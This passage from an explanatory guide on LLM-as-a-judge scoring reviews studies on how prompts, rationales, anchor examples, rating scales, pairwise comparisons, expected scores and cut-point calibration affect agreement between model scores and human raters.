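If several items share a source, such as five summaries of one article, the user should draw whole articles, because the summaries are not independent and drawing them separately makes the interval too narrow. Deutsch and colleagues tested several intervals on new summarisation systems and new articles. In one dataset, the 95 per cent interval from the formula contained the new correlation between the systems' average scores only 72 per cent of the time. Resampling both systems and articles raised that to 82 per cent. In the two other datasets, intervals from this resampling contained the new correlation between 94 and 98 per cent of the time.

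Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test to check whether the difference in correlation between two prompts could be due to chance. It detected real differences more often than resampling did. The test puts both prompts' scores on the same scale, swaps them at random for about half the items, and recalculates the difference. If thousands of random swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

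With four prompts and half a dozen measures, at least one result will probably look significant by chance. The user should choose one main measure before the test, such as the change in Spearman's correlation, and use the others to help interpret it.

### What disagreement among people hides

Errors in the human scores limit every correlation, as they did for the physics essays, and shrink any improvement. If two people's scores correlate at 0.6 and their errors are independent, the average of their scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Even a perfect rater would correlate with that average at only √0.75 = 0.87, and a gain of 0.10 in the correlation with true quality would appear as 0.087. If the two people's scores correlate at only 0.3, the highest possible correlation is 0.68 and the gain appears as 0.068, so the test needs at least 1.6 times as many items to detect it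 as it would at 0.6. The main reason to collect two human scores per item is that the user can't calculate these effects from one.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of such a test can depend on whether the human raters agree. GPT-4o scored model-written responses to instructions on a scale of 1 to 5, and three experts scored the same responses. GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with the experts' average score was 0.792 where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where two of them agreed, and 0.220 where all three differed. The drop probably reflects more than noise in the human scores, since responses that divide experts may also be harder to judge or closer together in quality. Disputed items belong in the test because removing them would raise the correlation without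 making GPT-4o a better rater.

A person's score can also be clearly wrong. Jiang and Bosch (2024), in *Short answer scoring with GPT-4*, describe a question that asked students for at least three pieces of information. One student wrote only "Other information", and the human rater gave it a 3. GPT-4 explained in its rationale that the answer deserved no more than 0, but the disagreement still counted as GPT-4's error.

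The second human score also provides a baseline for the model's agreement with a human rater. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that a model agreed more with the average of three annotators than the annotators did with each other, and attributes this to the averaging. It is fairer to compare the model and the second person with the same individual rater.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter check for users who want to replace a human rater with a model. It needs at least three human scores per item. The test repeatedly draws three of them, replaces one with the model's score, and measures agreement within the group before and after. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than about 10 per cent, allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where people agree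 at least fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.2 or more.

In one set of trials, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning. The number rose to 95 when each model used the best of five prompting techniques. Some of that rise may be luck, since picking the best of five results tends to favor lucky ones. More than half of the combinations still failed, and whether a combination passed depended mostly on the task.

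### Studies that varied examples and rationales

Jiang and Bosch ran a test similar to the four-prompt test with GPT-4. They used ten questions in science, biology and English from ASAP-SAS, a public set of school students' short answers, with 100 to 356 answers per question. Their basic prompt contained the scoring rubric and asked for a score followed by a rationale. Adding one scored example with notes for each possible score raised the average quadratic weighted kappa from 0.610 to 0.677. Kappa rose on nine of the ten questions and stayed almost the same on the other, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

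However, the examples were answers to the same question that GPT-4 was marking, so they also showed what a correct answer contained. On the five questions that came with a list of key points, adding this list alone raised kappa from 0.696 to 0.735, adding the scored examples alone raised it to 0.775, and adding both raised it to 0.758. About half of the gain from the examples could therefore have come from information about the correct answer, which an anchor for general writing quality would not provide.

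In a separate comparison without examples, Jiang and Bosch changed where the rationale came.

| Instruction | Average kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.611 | 61.9% |
| Score, then rationale | 0.610 | 62.8% |
| Rationale, then score | 0.573 | 61.9% |
| Rationale, then score in a second message | 0.604 | 63.0% |

Asking for the rationale first gave the lowest kappa, but the effect was inconsistent. Compared with asking for the score alone, it raised kappa on four questions and lowered it on six. On one English question, exact agreement rose from 64 to 71 per cent while kappa fell from 0.501 to 0.359. GPT-4 tended to give a 1 on this question, and giving the most common score more often could raise agreement while lowering kappa.

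Jiang and Bosch conclude that adding a rationale helps, but their averages hardly support this. They also never combined examples with a rationale before the score, so we don't know how the two interact. Kappa depends on both the level and the order of the scores, so part of the gain from examples may come from scores shifting up or down overall. The examples only slightly reduced GPT-4's tendency to favour certain scores on some questions.

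*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (2024) combined the two remedies. GPT-4 scored students' science answers with no examples, with five plain examples, and with five examples that included written reasoning. Across five parts of the scoring, plain examples lowered kappa on three, raised it on one and left one unchanged. Adding reasoning to the examples raised kappa on four parts, including one rise from 0.39 to 0.77, and lowered it on the other from 0.79 to 0.55. Average kappa was 0.59 with no examples, 0.54 with plain examples and 0.70 with examples that included reasoning. The comparison did not include reasoning without examples, so the reasoning might have worked just as well alone.

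Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score essays on three topics, using a separate call for each trait, such as organisation or word choice. Their edited prompts added three scored essays (low, middle and high) and further guidance, such as how to treat unfinished work. GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with human scores rose for all 13 combinations of trait and topic, by 0.052 on average. For word choice on one topic, it rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's correlation rose for five combinations, fell for seven and stayed the same for one, with an average change of about −0.005.

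Kendall's correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so its rise is better evidence of improved discrimination than the rise in kappa. But the examples and the extra guidance were added at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A four-prompt test with the same guidance in every prompt would avoid this problem.

The number of examples also mattered when GPT-4o gave each essay a single overall score. Cutting the 10 to 18 scored essays in the original prompts to three lowered the correlation from 0.437 to 0.387 on one topic and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another, but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on the third. The examples came with explanations on the two topics where the correlation fell, which is a reason to try anchors with explanations.

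On the instruction-following task, three examples raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.536 to 0.585 and Llama's from 0.470 to 0.578. Neither gain was statistically significant. The dataset had 250 responses, but they answered only 50 instructions, so they provided less independent evidence than 250 unrelated items would.

*LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports the largest change. GPT-4o scored school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence, using a prompt based on a rubric, scored examples and repeated scoring. Its agreement with human raters (kappa) ranged from 0.731 to 0.754 across three batches. When the researchers removed both the context from the prompts and the human oversight, kappa fell to −0.051, slightly worse than chance. This drop doesn't show how much the examples contributed, because GPT-4o may not have understood the task without the context, and the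 people overseeing the earlier batches may have caught mistakes.

### Agreement between models is not enough

Human scores are expensive, but *Agreement Without Alignment* shows why it is risky to do without them and choose the prompt on which several models agree most. In the study, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged a small set of items against each part of a rubric separately, to find the unclear parts. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the parts on which they disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other parts in the same way.

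On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement among the five models by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha, 95 per cent interval 0.046 to 0.092). The Kendall correlation between the models' average score and the experts' scores changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The models agreed more with each other without any detectable improvement in their agreement with the experts, though a gain in correlation of up to about 0.02 remains possible.

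In the control, rewriting the other parts of the rubric hardly changed agreement among the models, but the resulting scores correlated slightly better with the experts' scores than those from rewriting the disputed parts (0.516 against 0.494). The paired interval for that difference just reaches zero, so it may be chance. Still, a user who chose between the rubrics by agreement among the models would have picked the one with the lower correlation.

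If "relevant" in an instruction could mean either "on topic" or "important", rewriting it to say "on topic" will make the models agree more, even if the experts meant "important". *Agreement Without Alignment* therefore recommends using disagreement between models to find vague instructions, and human scores or the original annotation guidelines to decide what those instructions should mean.

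## Other ways to get usable differences

If neither rationales nor anchor examples have produced usable scores, a user can try several other methods. Some use information the model already produces, while others need more model calls or a set of human-scored items. Each addresses only some of the causes of compression.

### Reading more than the printed score

The expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, can break a tie between two essays when the model writes 8 for both. It also partly corrects the overuse of certain scores. Calculating it takes little extra work if the provider returns token probabilities.

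In the original tests on SummEval summaries, Liu and colleagues found that weighting raised GPT-4's average Spearman correlation with the experts only from 0.502 to 0.514, compared with a rise from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. They had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities.

Using expected scores lowered GPT-4's Kendall correlation from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way this measure handles ties. For example, if the human scores contain no ties and a rater orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly, orders 20 incorrectly and ties the other 20, its τ_b is 40 / √(100 × 80) = 0.447. If expected scores then split the tied pairs into 12 right and 8 wrong, τ_b drops to 44 / 100 = 0.440, but the share of pairs in the right order, counting each tie as half, rises from 70 to 72 per cent. Tests of this method should therefore include that share as well.

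When the probabilities are not available, the user can run the prompt several times at a temperature above 0 and average the scores. For the two essays from the first section, with expected scores of 7.80 and 8.35, a single run gives the right order about 72 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Averaging five runs raises this to about 93 per cent, and averaging ten raises it to about 98 per cent. The cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging can't help if the model gives both essays an 8 every time.

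Mike Thelwall has used averaging to rate the quality of academic research. In the study of journal articles described earlier, a single run of Gemma3 gave nearly all the articles 3 stars, which left little to rank. Averaging several runs can separate these articles. If the other runs all give 3 stars, an article that gets 4 stars in two runs out of ten averages 3.2, and one that gets 2 stars in one run out of ten averages 2.9. Averaging over prompts with slightly different wording, and allowing fractional scores, sometimes strengthened the correlation with human scores.

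### Signals inside the model

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compares expected scores with two other signals. To measure how much information printed scores lose, the study first had 12 models score every preferred and rejected response ten times at temperature 0.7. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so the results measure agreement with another model. Even the steadiest raters gave their most common score only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and the least steady did so 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

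The table shows results for three of the 12 raters. One of the study's two measures of agreement counts ties as failures and the other counts them as successes, so the difference between the two is the share of ties.

| Rater and scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher | Right order, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
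| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B, 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |

Llama 70B and InternLM both often gave the two responses the same score on the five-point scale. When the scores differed, Llama was usually right, but InternLM was right barely more often than wrong, so breaking its ties would not have made it a useful rater.

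Besides the expected score, the study tested the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. It also tested probes, small classifiers that predict quality from the model's internal activations just before it writes the score. Training a probe doesn't necessarily require human scores. One set of probes learned from GPT-4's preferences, and another learned to distinguish strong models' responses from weak models' responses. Probes require access to a model's internals, so they work with open-weight models but not with GPT-4.

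The next table compares printed scores on a 10-point scale with expected scores on three measures. The first, accuracy, is the share of pairs put in the right order, averaged over ten sets of preferences, with ties broken at random. The second is the average Pearson correlation with human or GPT-4 ratings. The third is the Spearman correlation with GPT-5-mini's ranking of 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

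| Rater | Accuracy on pairs, printed → expected | Correlation with ratings, printed → expected | Correlation with rankings, printed → expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 80% | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% → 80% | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.45 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% → 64% | 0.53 → 0.29 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

For the first three models, expected scores were better than printed scores for choosing between responses to the same prompt, but they matched the ratings no better. They are therefore most useful for picking the best of several similar items.

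Expected scores made Qwen3 14B's ratings much worse. The model still contained information that could be used to rank items, since the probability of "yes" and the probes both ordered 78 per cent of pairs correctly. The study attributes the failure to badly calibrated probabilities, so it makes sense to compare expected and printed scores on some human-scored items before switching.

The probability of "yes" was usually close to 0 or 1, and for all four models in the table it correlated less with the ratings than the printed scores did. Probes also correlated less with the ratings than the printed scores did, at about 0.47 for Phi-4.

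### Changing the scale

A scale with more levels can reduce ties without making ratings much more accurate. In the latent-information study, all 12 raters gave the preferred response a strictly higher score more often on the 10-point scale than on the five-point one. For InternLM, the share of pairs scored this way doubled. But most of the gain came from breaking ties, sometimes in favor of the preferred response and sometimes against it. With ties counted as half correct, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.9 to 3.4 percentage points and averaged 0.6.

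*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which scale produces the most agreement between models and people. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on each. The items came from six datasets covering tasks such as judging the similarity of sentences, the quality of summaries and the toxicity of statements.

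The study used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to measure agreement between the models' and the students' average scores. The ICC compares the differences between items with the disagreements between raters. It drops if one rater is more lenient or uses a narrower range, even when both put the items in the same order. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on the 0-to-10 scale and 0.840 on the 0-to-100 scale.

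These differences are small and varied by task. For summaries, the ICC was 0.582, 0.463 and 0.567 on the three scales, so the 10-point scale was the worst. For open-ended chatbot answers, it was 0.517, 0.570 and 0.470, so the 10-point scale was the best. Each dataset contributed only 25 items, too few to be confident about either ranking.

The students may also have caused part of the drop on the 0-to-10 scale. Agreement among the six men was 0.836 on that scale, 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.898 on the 0-to-100 scale. Agreement among the six women hardly changed between the two shorter scales. The models also agreed less with the men on the 0-to-10 scale. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's rank correlation with experts was highest on a 10-point scale when it gave single scores. The two results are compatible because rank correlation does not measure leniency or spread.

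A second test showed that changing the scale does more than stretch the scores. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and measured how well they agreed. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral judgements but 0.740 for chatbot answers. Some of the disagreement was probably random, since the models ran at temperature 1.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen scoring formats, including unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48. GPT-5-mini wrote answers to 2,284 questions and tasks, then scored them in every format. On the 0-to-5 scale, it gave the top score 78.9 per cent of the time. Many of the answers may have deserved it, because the tasks included mathematics problems that the model could often solve.

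The average score depended on the rating scale even after conversion to a range of 0 to 100. On difficult chat prompts, it was 97.4 with the 0-to-5 scale, 93.3 with both the 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales, and 89.9 with the scale from 0.74 to 1.48. A user who saw only these averages might think the last scale made the model more critical.

Further tests suggest the simpler explanation that the model may prefer round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5 per cent of cases, and a 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. When Kim and colleagues told the model to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer, the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent on mathematics problems. On the difficult chat prompts, it fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent.

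Kim and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid odd scales and to keep the same scale throughout a project. They don't show that any format is better at separating good answers from bad ones, because the study didn't compare formats on that and collected no human ratings. Changing the scale takes only a few words, so a user can try 0 to 5 and 1 to 10 on the same human-scored items and keep the one that agrees better with the human ranking.

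### Comparing items directly

Comparison gives the model a second item to judge against, which made GPT-5 much more accurate in Landesberg's test. The model can compare two items at a time or rank a larger group.

A set of pairwise results can be turned into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a quality λ:

P(A beats B) = e^(λ_A − λ_B) / (1 + e^(λ_A − λ_B))

If essay A's quality score, λ, is one unit higher than essay B's, A should win 73 per cent of the time. Software finds the values of λ that best fit all the results, so an essay that beats strong opponents ends up above one that beats only weak ones.

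In *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?*, Kim and Jo (2024) had GPT-4 rate two sets of school essays, either by scoring each essay against a rubric or by choosing the better essay in each pair. The average quadratic weighted kappa with the human raters was 0.567 for rubric scores and 0.674 for comparisons. The comparison figure rose to 0.776 when Kim and Jo converted the comparisons to a scale with values between the whole numbers. The kappa between two human raters was 0.734.

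The improvement from comparisons came almost entirely from one set of essays, as the averages of the published figures for each trait show.

| Essay set | Rubric scores | Comparisons | Comparisons, finer scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th grade, four traits, short level descriptions | 0.403 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| 10th grade, six traits, detailed level descriptions | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.843 |

GPT-4 scored single essays about as well as it compared pairs when it used the rubric for the older pupils, which had more than 500 words of description per trait. The shorter rubric had about 66 words per trait. Comparison may therefore have made up for a vague rubric, although the sets also differed in scale, length and the pupils' age. GPT-4 also wrote longer versions of the short rubric, but these did not have the same effect. Its average kappa for single essays was 0.400 or 0.435, depending on the version.

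Part of the gain may also come from how Kim and Jo converted the comparisons into scores. They stretched the results over the whole scale, which suited their sample because they had chosen test essays from across the range of human scores. They did not stretch the rubric scores. The values on the finer scale came from averages of the human raters' scores, which are easier to match than one person's scores. The test was also small, with 27 to 35 essays per trait.

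Comparisons show which of two essays is better, but not whether either is good enough to pass. If the results are stretched to fill a 1-to-6 scale, the weakest essay in a class gets a 1 even when every essay deserves a 4 or a 5. To recover an absolute scale, the user can include a few human-scored essays in the comparisons and use their positions to convert the other results.

The other drawback is the number of calls. Rating 50 essays takes 50 calls, but comparing every pair takes 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Presenting each pair in both orders doubles that to 2,450, but is advisable because an item's position can affect the model's choice. With 1,000 essays, there are 499,500 pairs. Comparing each essay with only ten others reduces the number to 250 for 50 essays and 5,000 for 1,000, but makes the scores less certain.

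Ranking a group in one call is cheaper. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to choose language models for a team. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, asked each candidate four questions and scored the whole interview from 1 to 10. The prompt included an instruction not to reward fluency and descriptions of five score levels. For instance, a 9 or 10 required technically flawless answers that included subtleties other models would miss. The prompt contained no sample interviews with scores.

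All ten candidates in the first group got a 9 or a 9.5, although Cao and colleagues saw clear differences in the quality of their answers. They then showed Qwen all ten interviews together, without names, and told it to score them against each other. It could repeat a score only if it found no real difference. If any ties remained, Qwen had to rank the tied candidates, who then got slightly different scores.

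This procedure guarantees different scores even for ten identical candidates, so the wider spread doesn't show that the candidates differ. Cao and colleagues did not compare the ranking with human judgements, but they measured how well the chosen teams performed. They used four ways of combining the models on three tests, which gave 12 results for each group of candidates. In the first group, the team with the highest interview scores beat the average of five random teams in nine of the 12 results, but lost in three of the four for programming. In a second group of 32 candidates, the top-scoring team beat the random average in only six of 12. The interviews may have provided useful information about the first group, but the results don't show how much the side-by-side scoring contributed.

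When candidates are rated in a group, each score depends on who else is in the group. Cao and colleagues could not fit all 32 candidates into one prompt, so they formed new groups three times and averaged the results to reduce this effect. Rating essays in batches calls for a similar step, because otherwise an average essay will score higher in a weak batch than in a strong one.

### Splitting the task into criteria

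When one impression determines several scores, the user can ask for each dimension in a separate call, which halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's audit. The user can also split a single dimension into smaller criteria and combine the results. Ten yes-or-no checks can produce 11 totals, even if the model would otherwise give almost every essay an 8.

Smaller criteria may direct the model to faults it would otherwise miss, but scores stay compressed if it still misses them. Suppose a rater correctly passes 96 per cent of the points that are fine but catches only 25 per cent of the faults, about the level of many raters in Jain and colleagues' test. On ten checks, an essay with no faults scores 9.6 on average. An essay with four faults averages 6 × 0.96 + 4 × 0.75 = 8.76, so a true difference of four points shrinks to 0.84.

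Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of setting up a rater:

- **Single rubric:** the model scores the item with one complete rubric.
- **Metaprompting:** a language model first refines the rubric.
- **List of items:** the model works through an itemised list of criteria.
- **Criteria decomposition:** the rubric becomes a tree of smaller criteria.
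- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for a better prompt.

The tests used five models on school essays, two sets of biology tasks and a set of responses to harmful requests, all with expert grades. The single rubric did best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline raters. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. Metaprompting and DSPy also did poorly, often because they added noise or overfitted the artificial examples used to tune them. A list of items sometimes helped small models and tasks with many separate requirements, but had no consistent advantage.

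This is good evidence against splitting criteria by default. The simplest method was also the cheapest, and in several cases it was at least as accurate as people without expert training while taking less than a thousandth of the time and money. But average error combines leniency, compression and poor discrimination. A decomposed rubric could order the items better and still have a larger error because its total is too low. A user could then correct the total. Dev and colleagues recommend checking any rater against experts in the relevant field before using it.

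### Correcting the scores afterwards

If GPT-4's scores are in roughly the right order, the user can keep the same prompt and convert the scores to the human scale. This requires human scores for some of the items. The simplest conversion is rescaling, which adjusts the mean and standard deviation. Another is to set cut-points, the GPT-4 scores at which one human score level ends and the next begins.

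In this invented example, people scored ten essays from 1 to 5, and a model scored each one several times on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average | 7.1 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| After cut-points | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

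People gave one essay a 1, three a 2, three a 3, two a 4 and one a 5. Cut-points at 7.2, 7.7, 8.15 and 8.7 divide the model's scores into groups of the same sizes. A new essay with an average of 8.4 would get a 4. Rescaling and rounding give the same results for these ten essays.

Cut-points are more flexible, because the gap between a 1 and a 2 can differ from the gap between a 4 and a 5. But they need more human-scored items, because the user has to estimate every boundary.

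Neither method can correct the errors on essays 4 and 5. People preferred essay 4, but the model gave it a lower average. Let f be any correction that never turns a higher score into a lower one:

if s₄ < s₅, then f(s₄) ≤ f(s₅)

This kind of correction can at best make the two essays equal, and it leaves tied scores tied. Stretching therefore helped the earlier rater B, whose order was right, but not rater C. Changing the order requires new information, such as more runs, direct comparisons or another measurement of the items.

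Whole-number scores are harder to correct. If the averages in the table were rounded, only 7, 8 and 9 would remain. Three values allow only two cut-points, so at least two of the five human levels could never be assigned.

### What a hundred human-scored essays can do

Rangel and Davalos tested cut-points on their 1,000 school essays, where the models' scores bunched in the middle of a scale from 1 to 6. Using 25 to 400 human-scored essays, they first placed the cut-points to match the distribution of human scores, then moved them one at a time to raise quadratic weighted kappa. They applied the cut-points to the remaining essays and repeated the process with 40 random splits for each sample size.

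With 100 human-scored essays, the results on the remaining essays were:

| Method | Kappa | Essays off by 2 or more points | Scores of 2, 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, no correction | 0.575 | 6.6% | 97% |
| Best model, cut-points | 0.538 | 19.6% | 68% |
| Average of three models, cut-points | 0.621 | 10.2% | 80% |
| Essay length, cut-points | 0.688 | 6.1% | 81% |
| Three models and length, cut-points | 0.758 | 3.2% | 82% |

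Human raters gave 85 per cent of the essays a 2, 3 or 4. Applying cut-points to the best model's whole-number scores removed the compression, but tripled the share of large errors and lowered kappa. Cut-points did worse than no correction until 400 human-scored essays were available, when kappa was 0.601 with them and 0.590 without. Averaging the scores of three models gave more distinct values between which to place the cut-points.

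The best method combined the models' average score with the number of words. In one split, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average score + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

with cut-points at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. All three models gave one essay of 610 words a 3. Its combined score was 3.68, which is above three of the cut-points, so it received a 4. The human score was 5.

Rangel and Davalos's results only partly support their conclusion that calibration limits the models' scores more than ability does. Applying cut-points to the average of three models raised kappa from 0.575 to 0.621, and adding essay length raised it to 0.758. Length is new information that can change the order of the essays, so the larger improvement was more than a correction of the scale.

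It is also doubtful that length made the scores fairer. The human scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with length, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models' scores. Longer essays may have been better, or the human raters may have rewarded length for its own sake. If they did, the combined method copies their bias, and pupils could raise their grades by padding their essays. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter to pupils. They recommend it as a baseline that shows how much agreement a user could get without judging the writing.

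A correction may also fail on new tasks. When Rangel and Davalos fitted the combined method to essays on six topics and applied it to a seventh, the average kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the best model without correction. But on the topic with the longest essays, the correction lowered kappa from 0.70 to 0.63, because the relationship between length and human scores differed there. A user who changes the topic, the type of item or the model therefore needs a few new human scores to check that the correction still works.
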